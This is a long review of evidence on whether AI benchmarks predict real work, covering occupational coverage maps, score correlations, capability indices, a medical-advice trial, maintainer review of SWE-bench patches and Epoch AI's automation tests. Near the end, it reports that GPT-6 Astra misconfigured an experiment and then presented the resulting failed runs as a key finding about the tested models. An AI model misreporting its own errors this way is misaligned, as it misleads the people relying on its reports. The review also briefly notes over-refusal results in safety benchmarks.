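Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy*, published in October 2026, uses the same general method with a stricter threshold. A language model tags each prompt in 29 benchmarks with every O*NET task the prompt seems to match, and a task counts as covered only if at least five prompts are tagged with it. The benchmarks cover 924 of 18,797 tasks, or about 5%. Of 923 occupations, 208 have at least one covered task.

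An occupation counts as covered if benchmarks test just one of its tasks, which is a lenient standard. O*NET lists about 20 tasks per occupation, and the 208 covered occupations average between four and five covered tasks, so most of the work in a typical covered occupation is untested.

Mercor also estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no benchmark coverage. This figure relies on another language model's estimates of how long workers spend on each task. It includes time spent cooking, cleaning and driving, which few people would expect a benchmark for office agents to test.

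Mercor sells tests and training data, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that most work is untested. In *Organizing human intelligence to power the AI economy*, it describes itself as an AI data company and says it pays experts more than $4 million a day to train models. Its chief executive, Foody (2026), announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* $750 million in new funding at a valuation of $20 billion, to be spent on evaluations, further training of models and infrastructure for companies' agents.

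Mercor also chose the 29 benchmarks, including its own APEX tests, and had human experts check the model's tags only on APEX. It publishes its selection rules, calls the results provisional, and acknowledges that an incomplete list of benchmarks will make coverage look lower than it is, by an amount that is hard to estimate.

### Thresholds and results

| | Wang and colleagues | Mercor |
|---|---|---|
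| Benchmarks | 43 | 29 |
| Items needed to cover a category | 1 | 5 |
| Job families covered | 13 of 23 | 16 of 22 |
| Occupations covered | Not reported | 208 of 923 |
| General activities covered | 35 of 41 | Not reported |

Mercor finds broader coverage of job families, even though it uses fewer benchmarks and a higher threshold. The most likely reason is that it limited the number of benchmarks from each family, largely because popular benchmarks contain so much software engineering and research, and preferred tasks that resemble ordinary business work. The two labelling models may also have differed in how freely they assigned categories.

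The 56.5% figure is for broad job families and the 5% figure is for individual tasks, so they don't conflict. The next table compares three fields that Wang and colleagues identify as highly digital but neglected, and includes employment figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

| Job family | Digital share of work | Share of benchmark placements | Share of US employment | Occupations Mercor counts as covered |
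|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% | 7.2% | 21 of 56 |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% | 1.7% | 19 of 56 |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% | 0.8% | 5 of 7 |

Management has the largest gap, at about a fifth of its share of employment. Law looks neglected when measured by emphasis but well served when measured by coverage, because a few dozen well-placed items are enough to cover five occupations. Both studies put computing well ahead, and Mercor counts 29 of the 36 computing occupations as covered, despite the limit on benchmarks per family.

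The choice of what to map affects the result as much as the threshold does. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) assigns 452 whole benchmarks to the 41 general activities and finds that they cover only 24; the other 17 are physical or managerial. Yet it lists 21 benchmarks under "Assisting and Caring for Others", nine of which are versions or offshoots of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Such an exam can include questions about nursing, but it doesn't test whether a model can care for people.

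The 5% figure is also low partly because its denominator includes physical work. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) used GPT-4o to select 2,131 O*NET tasks that workers can finish on a computer and do more than once a month, in occupations that mainly use computers. Wang and colleagues count 5,806 tasks that involve computer use. Coverage would be at most 43% of the shorter list or 16% of the longer one, and would be that high only if all 924 tasks that Mercor counts as covered were on the list.

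### From skew to irrelevance

A benchmark skewed towards programming can still be useful to people who don't program. Matching benchmarks exactly to employment would also be strange. Food preparation and serving accounts for 8.8% of US jobs, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, so benchmarks matched this way would have more than twice as many items on restaurant work as on computing.

AI use is also distributed differently from employment. In Anthropic's March 2026 data, computing and mathematical tasks made up a share of Claude.ai conversations roughly ten times as large as their share of US jobs. A heavy emphasis on programming in benchmarks is defensible for Claude.ai users, but much harder to defend for users of consumer ChatGPT, who seldom ask about programming.

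Programming is also useful in other occupations. An accountant's agent may write a script to reconcile two spreadsheets, and a biologist's may write one to clean data. Wang and colleagues accept this but argue that general software tests miss the demands of other fields. For example, a script that runs without errors is little use to an accountant if it applies the wrong tax rule.

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), by some of the same researchers, uses a small set of tasks designed around skills that many occupations share, instead of testing thousands of tasks separately. The researchers report that these skills are involved in 71.9% of the daily tasks in the work they studied. This is a reasonable way to choose items, but it assumes that an agent that can analyse data for one job can also do so for another. Mapping can't confirm that, because it uses descriptions of the work, not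 results.

O*NET's descriptions are also coarse. One of the 22 tasks it lists for lawyers is preparing legal documents, which includes wills, patent applications and leases. Mercor would count the whole task as covered with only five prompts about leases. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) adds that a task may sound suitable for AI but depend in practice on physical access, live interaction or exact execution. A benchmark item can match the description without testing any of these requirements.

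O*NET omits some work altogether. Stanford researchers who interviewed workers about their jobs found 79 unlisted tasks in six occupations, according to EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O*NET Database* (2026). That is about 13 per occupation, compared with the 20 or so that O*NET usually lists. Both faults tend to make benchmark coverage look better than it is.

Because of this skew, there is little direct evidence about how well agents do many jobs, although existing scores may still be relevant to most workers. One could in principle calculate a separate score for management from its roughly 270 placements, but those items come from many benchmarks, and some may involve management only incidentally.

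### Ease of checking and economic value

Wang and colleagues argue that benchmark makers choose what to test more for convenience than for economic value. They measure a field's economic value by multiplying the number of workers in each occupation by their typical salary. Management ranks high on this measure and is highly digital, yet benchmarks contain few management items. Programming tasks are easy to describe in writing, and a program can check the answers. Checking whether a manager hired the right person is much harder, since the answer may not be clear for a year.

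Benchmark makers may favour programming because it is easy to check, which would fit the heavy use of exact matching that Bean and colleagues found in conference benchmarks. But Wang and colleagues did not measure how easy each kind of work is to check. Benchmark makers may also favour programming because they program themselves, because open-source code is free, or because programmers were among the first to pay for agents.

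Mercor instead reads the field as "focusing on the largest labor markets first". It compared tasks in occupations with different wage bills (the total pay of everyone in the occupation), accounting for whether earlier research had judged each task exposed to AI. Tasks in occupations with larger wage bills were more likely to have at least five prompts. For example, benchmarks heavily cover lawyers' AI-exposed tasks but barely cover those of legal secretaries and court clerks.

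However, Mercor selected benchmarks partly for their economic value, so its list would probably favour large, well-paid occupations even if benchmark makers in general did not. Both explanations could also be true, since makers could choose a field because its work is easy to check and then choose the best-paid occupation within it. To test which matters more, researchers could ask people to rate how easily a program could check each O*NET task, then add those ratings to Mercor's comparison. If convenience is the main cause, the ratings should predict coverage better than the wage bill does.

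### Three design principles

Wang and colleagues propose three principles for benchmark makers. The first is to widen coverage, either by testing neglected digital fields such as management and law or by sampling across many fields. They also want more items that involve other people. Coverage is a weak target by itself, as the example of the ten job families shows, because a maker could add five token items per field and barely change the average score. Separate scores for each field would solve that problem, provided each field has enough items.

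The second principle is realistic complexity. In their data, 27.0% of tasks needed only one work activity, and only 8.5% involved more than three job families. Automatically generated benchmarks such as ColBench tended to be simpler than those written by people. The researchers therefore advise benchmark makers who generate tasks automatically to start from combinations of activities that occur in real jobs.

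The third is to score work in smaller pieces. Wang and colleagues divided records of agents' actions into steps and measured complexity by the number of steps. They defined an agent's autonomy as the highest complexity at which it still meets a chosen success rate. Suppose an agent succeeds on 95% of three-step tasks, 82% of six-step tasks and 55% of twelve-step tasks. A single average would not show that a user who needs 80% reliability could give it six-step tasks and divide up anything longer.

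Counting steps works better for some jobs than others. The researchers acknowledge that the count leaves out how much the steps depend on each other and how much the situation changes along the way. A manager settling a dispute between two departments may need only three steps, but each depends on how people reacted to the one before.

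## Statistical tests of whether benchmark scores predict other results

A defender of public benchmarks can accept that their items are a skewed sample of real requests and jobs. If models that do well at contest mathematics also tend to do well at drafting contracts and planning lessons, a mathematics contest will rank them in roughly the right order for lawyers and teachers. Similarly, people who can read the letters on an optician's chart usually read road signs well too.

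This is probably the best argument for convenient test questions, and researchers can check it by comparing benchmark scores with other results.

### Rank and level

A benchmark can predict which model will do better at a job, or how well a model will do it. Some invented figures show the difference:

| | Exam score | Invoices processed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 20% |
| Model B | 75% | 30% |
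| Model C | 90% | 40% |

The exam ranks the three models in the same order as their success on real invoices, so a firm that has to pick one should pick C. However, C will process far fewer than 90% of the firm's invoices correctly. For these three models, real success is always two-thirds of the exam score minus 20 points. The firm could use that formula to correct its prediction, but only after trying several models on real invoices, and the formula might not hold for the next model.

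Correlations measure the first kind of prediction. The usual (Pearson) correlation shows how close the points lie to a straight line, and Spearman's ρ does the same for ranks. Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs that two tests put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders, so a τ of 0.5 means that 75% of pairs are in the same order on both. All three equal 1 for the table above, so a high correlation is no evidence that a model is good enough to use. Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* similarly argues that a benchmark can guide progress without certifying that a system is ready.

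### Benchmark scores and human ratings

*Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025) tests the defence most directly. The researchers paid 2,104 people to compare answers from Meta's Llama 2 chat models with answers from GPT-3.5, on 11,291 single prompts and 2,081 longer conversations. The prompts included requests for help making minestrone and rewording an angry note about a parking space. At least three people rated each pair of answers on a seven-point scale. The researchers correlated 55 human-rating scores, one for each kind of request, with scores on 160 benchmarks and parts of benchmarks.

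Most of the correlations between benchmark scores and human ratings were strongly positive. The nutrition and sociology parts of MMLU were among the best predictors, along with several old tests of common sense and reading. But human ratings for safety and for two kinds of adversarial prompt, meant to draw out dishonest or harmful answers, tended to fall as benchmark scores rose. Ratings for help with language and for open-ended questions were unrelated to most benchmarks. Help with language includes rewording a user's text, one of the most common uses of ChatGPT.

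The study had thousands of raters but only four models, which severely limits it. The four came from one family and differed mainly in size, from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, so any two measures that improve with size would correlate. Four models can also be ranked in only 24 ways, so even if every benchmark were unrelated to every human rating, about 370 of the 8,800 pairings would still rank the models identically by chance.

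*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) repeats earlier advice to use at least ten models in such comparisons. It estimates that a rank correlation across 15 models has a standard error of about 0.27 when the true correlation is near zero. The same formula, 1/√(*n* − 1), gives 0.58 for four models.

Schaeffer and colleagues also tried to predict the human ratings themselves. They fitted a formula to three of the four models, using about 150 benchmark scores, and predicted the ratings of the fourth. The predictions came close, but in two of the four trials the missing model was between others in size, so the formula only had to estimate a value between known ones. The researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions from such a small sample. Their results are decent evidence that a larger Llama 2 model was better both on tests and in conversation, but they offer little help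 to someone choosing between different companies' models.

### The common factor

Larger studies have looked at whether models that do well on one test also do well on others, as the defence assumes. Psychologists have known since 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. They summarise this with a common factor, which is a single number per person that accounts for as much as possible of the variation across all the tests.

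Several groups have done the same calculation for language models. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) was an early example, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used more recent models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) used a small set of well-known tests. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) tested open models of up to 14 billion parameters.

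| Study | Models | Tests | Variation explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 61 | 24 | 70% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The comparable figure for people is usually 40% to 60%. These percentages are above zero even when the tests are uncorrelated. If every pair of *K* tests has correlation *r*, the main component explains (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) / *K* of the variation. With five tests, that is 90% when *r* is 0.875 and 20% when *r* is 0.

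Model builders may report 40 or more benchmark results with a release, and *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes a method that predicts most of them from a handful. But a single underlying factor does not always explain the scores. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three, for reasoning, comprehension and predicting text.

It is also unclear what the common factor is. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that it is largely a stand-in for model size, because bigger models do better at nearly everything. That matters much more to someone choosing between two large models than to someone choosing between a small model and a large one.

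Safety scores are harder to predict from other benchmark scores. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* compared how 53 models ranked on 48 usable benchmarks. Rankings on knowledge tests matched those on reasoning tests about as closely as they matched those on other knowledge tests. But many tests meant to measure the same kind of safety hardly agreed at all, and models that scored well on refusing harmful requests tended to score badly on tests of unnecessary refusal. A customer-service company would care about both kinds of refusal and could not infer either from a mathematics score.

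These studies also compare tests only with other tests. They make it plausible that scores carry over to real work, but they don't show it.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses the same pattern to put models on a single scale, even if they have never taken the same test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind its Epoch Capabilities Index. Google DeepMind paid for the work, and two of the five authors are employed there. The predicted score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

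score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α<sub>b</sub>(*C*<sub>m</sub> − *D*<sub>b</sub>)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>).

*C*<sub>m</sub> is the model's capability, *D*<sub>b</sub> is the benchmark's difficulty, and α<sub>b</sub> controls how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

Ho and colleagues estimate GPT-4o's capability at 1.77 and GPT-5's at 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the formula predicts scores of 33% for GPT-4o and 88% for GPT-5. If the difficulty were 4, both would score below 2%, and the benchmark would barely distinguish them. No single benchmark can distinguish models across the whole range of capability, so the index combines easy and hard ones.

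A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all the possible combinations. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared through a third that shares a benchmark with each. The published index uses more convenient units. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the index draws on tests of coding, mathematics, agents, knowledge and writing.

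Ho and colleagues checked their scale against results from METR, an organisation that measures the longest tasks, in human working time, that a model can do without failing too often. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest. The scale explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of task length (*R*² = 0.85). GPQA Diamond alone explained 75%, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. FrontierMath explained 97%, but on only about ten models.

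Combining tests seems to predict performance on METR's tasks better than relying on a typical single test. But METR's tasks are themselves a test, mostly of software work. The models also ranged from very weak to very strong, which makes a high figure easier to get.

The method assumes that one number can describe a model, which Ho and colleagues admit is false. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified but worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, where Gemini models did better than predicted. A company choosing a model to read maps would miss useful information if it looked only at the index. Two models can also tie on the index but differ clearly in practice, as Epoch AI found when it had models attempt its staff's work and graded the results.

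### Hardt's case for rankings

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, has developed a theory of why flawed benchmarks are useful. Quanta Magazine interviewed him about his new book on the subject in *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" because researchers ignored the statistical rules for using them and the field advanced anyway.

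*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* argues that rankings carry over from one dataset to another much better than scores do. Its main evidence comes from image-recognition programs. Those that did best on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, usually did best on the much larger ImageNet too. Researchers also built ImageNot, a deliberately different dataset of noisy web images, and trained the best-known ImageNet designs on it from scratch. The designs' accuracy changed, but their ranking stayed the same.

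Hardt doesn't think this carries over automatically to language models. In the image experiments, every model was trained on the same data. Companies train language models on different and often secret data, so one model may have been trained on far more material similar to the test than another.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) compared 56 models in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. Models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than earlier models trained with the same amount of computing power. When the researchers gave every model the same extra training on similar questions, the newer models' advantage disappeared. This differs from contamination because the older models caught up by practicing the type of question, without seeing the test answers.

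Zhang and colleagues also tested the effect of equal training, using 61 models and 24 benchmarks. For the models as released, the average τ between two benchmarks was 0.52, which means that two benchmarks typically ranked about 76% of model pairs in the same order. After equal training, the average τ rose to 0.76, or 88% of model pairs. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Between the two mathematics tests, τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

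Hardt's claim about rankings is therefore fairly well supported for small open models after equal preparation. But most people use a model as released, so the lower figure is the relevant one for them. In the 2026 conference version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues accept that ordinary testing is still useful for judging whether a model is ready to deploy. Outsiders also usually can't retrain the leading commercial models for a fair comparison.

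Another of Hardt's conditions concerns leaderboards that combine many tasks. For example, a leaderboard might rank models by the share of rivals they beat, averaged over three tasks. If model B beats model A on two tasks and loses the third, it leads by 67% to 33%. Two weak models then join. They lose to both A and B on the first two tasks, but on the third they beat B and lose to A. B still averages 67%, while A rises to 78% and takes the lead, although neither model has changed. Hardt argues that the more varied the tasks, the more sensitive a combined ranking is to such irrelevant changes.

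He also doubts that LLM judges can keep benchmarks useful once models outperform the people who grade them. Such judges favour their own answers, and statistical corrections don't help much when the model being tested is at least as good as the judge. At best, he says, using a judge with these corrections helps as much as doubling the number of human-checked answers.

### Practice that raises many scores at once

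Benchmark results conflict when a builder prepares a model for some benchmarks and neglects others. Practice at a whole style of test makes the results agree more. For example, training a model on thousands of multiple-choice questions may raise its scores on every multiple-choice benchmark, but a user who asks it to write a letter may notice no difference.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that newer models had no unfair advantage on two older tests, ARC and HellaSwag, until the researchers rewrote the items as multiple-choice questions in the style of MMLU. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* reports that a shared scoring format predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. Part of the common factor may therefore be skill at taking tests.

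*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) compares a small mathematics model with versions that other groups had trained further. Those versions scored 27 points higher on average, but the gap almost vanished once Wang and Heckel made all the models equally familiar with the task. Models that had learned from the answers of a much stronger model kept a lead, however, so further training can bring real gains as well as familiarity.

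In *Line Goes Up?*, Fodor (2025) compares training models for a benchmark to coaching people for intelligence tests, which raises their scores but makes those scores worse predictors of anything else. He concludes that benchmarks are unreliable measures of general ability. This conclusion goes further than the evidence on rankings supports, and many of his examples concern models of GPT-4's generation. Still, the comparison is a good reason to distrust a correlation measured before developers began training for the test.

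### Close rivals

Most buyers choose among a few strong models, but most of these correlations include much weaker ones. The next table uses invented figures for eight models:

| Model | Benchmark score | Success at a real job |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 10% |
| B | 40% | 25% |
| C | 60% | 45% |
| D | 80% | 60% |
| E | 90% | 72% |
| F | 91% | 70% |
| G | 92% | 71% |
| H | 93% | 69% |

Across all eight models, the correlation between benchmark score and performance at the job is above 0.99. Among the top four it is −0.8, and the model with the highest score performs worst of the four. The benchmark therefore distinguishes A from E well, but using it to choose between E and H would lead to picking the worse model.

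Statisticians call this restriction of range. If the correlation is *r* across all models, and the scores of a smaller group have only a fraction *u* of the full spread, the expected correlation within that group is

*ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²),

provided that the relationship is a straight line with the same scatter throughout. A correlation of 0.9 falls to 0.46 in a group with a quarter of the spread, and to 0.20 in a group with a tenth.

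Krakauer found similar drops in real data when he divided his models by release date and compared their scores on four tests. Among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, the average correlation between tests was 0.90, and one factor explained 92% of the variation. Among four models from September 2024 onwards, the figures were 0.43 and 64%. Four models are too few to prove a change, and newer models may also specialise more, which would lower the correlations. Pooling models from different periods can inflate the correlations if the early models are weak at everything and the later ones are strong at everything.

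Ceiling effects, where strong models answer nearly every question correctly, make the problem worse. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) examined five benchmarks item by item and found that each gave the least information about the strongest models tested on it. On one benchmark, where the models had similar ability, the correlation between raw accuracy and estimated capability was only 0.21.

*Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) tried to predict which of two closely ranked recent models would do better on a benchmark it had set aside. Its predictions were somewhat better when they used eight other benchmarks instead of four. A buyer choosing between two such models should probably look at many results or try both models on the intended work.

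### Votes, sales and success in use

A correlation also depends on the quality of the results that researchers want to predict. Researchers often try to predict human preferences, but people can prefer a confident wrong answer, and their votes vary. If half the variation in a set of ratings were random, even a benchmark that measured quality perfectly would correlate with them at only √0.5, or about 0.71. Shared biases, however, raise correlations. If voters and an LLM judge both like long answers, their rankings will agree more, even if the longer answers aren't better.

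*RehearsalBench* (2026) compared benchmark scores and votes with how well models forecast the results of real changes at companies. Across 12 models, the rankings on its own benchmark and on the real changes had a correlation of 0.92. The same five models led both rankings, but in a different order. One Claude Sonnet model fell from second on the benchmark to fifth on the real changes.

Ranking models by votes on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) put only 60% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing and 67% for ranking by price. The comparison with votes covered 11 models and was not part of the original plan, so it is only suggestive. Forecasting is also very different from what voters judge, and votes may better predict other things, such as whether people enjoy using a chatbot. The benchmark had an advantage because it was built for the same kind of forecasting, so its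 0.92 is weak evidence that a benchmark in one subject, such as mathematics, can predict performance in another, such as business advice.

There is even less evidence from deployed products. Fodor complains that few benchmark makers show any link between scores and useful work. In Bean and colleagues' review, only about 5% of the benchmarks came with a comparison to a more realistic setting. Fodor also cites interviews with 19 analysts, researchers and industry staff who had used benchmarks to make decisions about models. Most of them doubted that the scores were relevant to real tasks. These are professional opinions, and they could be wrong about how well the scores predict real-world results.

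Sales and user numbers would not settle whether benchmark scores reflect quality either. People choose products partly for their price or familiarity, or because an employer has bought them. Companies also advertise high scores to attract customers, so scores could correlate with adoption even if they had nothing to do with quality. Retention is a little better as evidence because users have tried the product, but some may stay because moving their files is a nuisance.

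A company that runs a product on several models could do a much stronger test. It could assign users to models at random, keep the price and the rest of the product the same, and record how often each model's work needed correcting. With ten or more models of similar strength, it could see which public benchmarks had predicted the results.

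## Trials and expert grading of real work

To find out what happens when people act on a model's answers, researchers have to give people a model and measure the results, or ask experts to grade its work as they would a colleague's. Correlations between tests can't show this. Trials and expert grading are slow and expensive, so there are far fewer such studies than benchmarks.

In several of these studies, models did worse in practice than their benchmark scores suggested. This has at least four possible causes. The real tasks may differ from those in the benchmark, or the people who receive the work may apply a stricter standard than the scoring rule. The person using the model may make mistakes in asking the question or using the answer. The model may also lack information that the benchmark would have supplied.

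Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security*, make a similar division for programming. They describe an evaluation by features such as its task, context, checks and human involvement, and argue that two scores are comparable only if researchers control or analyse the differences in these features. Benchmark makers can remove only some causes of a gap by choosing better questions.

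### Medical advice for the public

A chatbot that can identify the right diagnosis can still be little help to the person asking. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomised trial run from Oxford. Andrew Bean also led the review of conference benchmarks.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that each scenario might involve. The researchers then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK, who each worked through up to two scenarios as if they had the symptoms. They had to choose a course of action and name the conditions behind their choice.

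Three groups each used one language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all from 2024). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses. The table shows how often at least one relevant condition came up at each stage.

| Stage | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
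| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

The first drop came partly from what participants left out of their messages. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only some of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the participant added more symptoms later, sometimes in reply to a question from the model.

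The models made mistakes too. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One was told to lie down in a dark room, and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

The second drop was larger for all three models. Participants often left a relevant condition out of their answer even though the model had mentioned it. On average, a model suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of its suggestions were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they would have done nearly as well by picking from the model's suggestions at random.

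Part of the overall drop may come from the scoring. An answer was correct if it included at least one relevant condition, so longer lists were more likely to be marked correct, and participants gave short ones. But the scoring can't explain why the control group did better, with odds of naming a relevant condition 1.76 times those of the people who used a model.

The models were less accurate at choosing a course of action, getting it right 56.3% of the time on average when working alone. Participants chose correctly about 43% of the time, with no significant difference between those who used a model and those who didn't.

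Exam questions could not have revealed these failures. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, and the models mostly reached the 60% pass mark. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right. Exam questions supply all the facts and require only an answer from the model, so nobody has to decide which symptoms to mention or whether to believe the reply.

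The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients did better than the real people, and their results were only weakly related to the human ones. A benchmark with simulated conversations may therefore miss the same failures as an exam, even if it looks much more realistic.

The trial was also artificial, because none of the participants had the symptoms they were asking about. Someone with a real headache knows how bad it is and can answer questions about it, but may also be frightened. Newer models may be better at asking for missing details, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to how they would perform, but exam scores alone can't show whether the problem has gone away.

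### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench accepts a patch if it passes the hidden tests. Project maintainers also want readable code that follows the project's conventions. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measures how much these extra requirements affect whether a patch would be merged.

Four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

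The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and would have merged only 68% of them. METR used this figure to correct for strict or inconsistent reviewing. For example, if maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 34 / 68, or 50%.

On average, the adjusted score was 24.2 percentage points below the models' score on the automatic tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Even with the adjustment, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would have been rejected.

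The correction is rough because it is based on only 47 patches. The true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. But even at 54% the gap would be about 16 points, so overly strict reviewers are unlikely to explain it.

Some of the rejections were about style, but others were for patches that broke other code or did not fix the reported problem. The tests therefore missed some real bugs as well as untidy code. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Claude models, and a buyer could not see this from the test results.

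Automatic tests can also reject valid patches. METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. When it checked a few of these failures, covering 27 tasks, it found one task where the tests had rejected a valid patch. Because the sample was so small, the true rate could be as high as 19%. OpenAI's audit of the hardest tasks found many overly strict tests, so METR's assumption may slightly understate the models' performance.

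The models also had only one attempt at each task and got no comments from reviewers. Human programmers usually revise their patches after a review, and a model might fix many of the faults in its patches if someone pointed them out. METR therefore does not treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do. It found weak evidence that the gap was widening over time, but this mostly disappeared when it looked only at models that were the best available when they were released.

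METR's 2025 randomised trial measured how long work took rather than whether it was accepted. Experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, even though the best models of the time could complete 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own. METR suggests the maintainers' verdicts make this slowdown slightly less surprising.

A model can pass many tests and still slow a developer down. Suppose, as an invented example, that a repair takes 60 minutes by hand, while prompting an agent and checking its patch takes 20, and that the developer starts again by hand after a bad patch. If half of the patches are usable, the average repair takes 20 + 0.5 × 60 = 50 minutes. If only a quarter are usable, it takes 20 + 0.75 × 60 = 65 minutes. So if half of the patches pass the tests but only a quarter are usable, a developer who relied on the test score would expect to save ten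 minutes per repair but would lose five on average.

The balance depends on how often the agent succeeds and how long its work takes to check, and both have changed since early 2025. The trial is good evidence about the tools those developers had, but not about current agents.

### Twenty attempts at one analysis

Most benchmarks mark an answer right or wrong, so a small error counts as much as a disastrous one. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (Perrett, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) examines how large a model's errors were and how much its work varied between attempts.

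The study used a statistics competition from 2016. Nine entries came from teams of PhD-level statisticians. Each team had to write a single program to analyse 7,700 datasets without seeing them. For each dataset, the program had to estimate the effect of a treatment that the organisers had not assigned at random. The organisers had simulated the treatments and outcomes, so they knew the right answers.

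Perrett and colleagues gave the same instructions to OpenAI's Codex 5.2 and collected 20 programs. Three did not run. Eight had errors similar to those of the middle-ranking competition entries, and none matched the best. Two had a typical error of more than 100 billion standard deviations, whereas statisticians call an effect of 0.8 standard deviations large.

Anyone who ran those two programs on real data would probably notice at once that the answers were impossible. The program with a typical error of about 3 standard deviations could do more damage, because its results might look believable. Averaging the results would not help much, because the two programs with impossible answers would dominate the average error, and a simple pass rate would not show how wrong the failures were.

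The comparison somewhat disadvantages the model. Each human team could work on its entry before submitting it, while the researchers counted every program Codex produced. A company could run several attempts and compare them before using one. Codex 5.2 is also no longer OpenAI's latest model. But a user who asks once and trusts the result is relying on a single such program, and one benchmark score would not show how much the result depends on luck.

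### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, starting with one researcher's attempt to automate his job. The models failed all of his tasks. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* explains that the idea is to choose tasks people do regularly and keep checking how well AI can do them.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe a larger version from October 2026 that covered five categories of work, including graphic design and planning research. They scored six models with rubrics based on what Epoch AI expects of an employee. A score of 100% means that Epoch AI would be happy to automate the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came first, both averaging 65%.

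Hong and colleagues would have rejected or revised the work on every task if a person had submitted it, so a score of 65% does not mean that 65% of the work was usable. The models may also have met the easier criteria and missed the harder ones. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments.

In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the tested models' output limit too low, so 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A scoring program that checked only whether the experiment had run and produced a report would have missed the mistake.

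*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports on a second round in November, again with six models. None met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but when their work was graded by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher.

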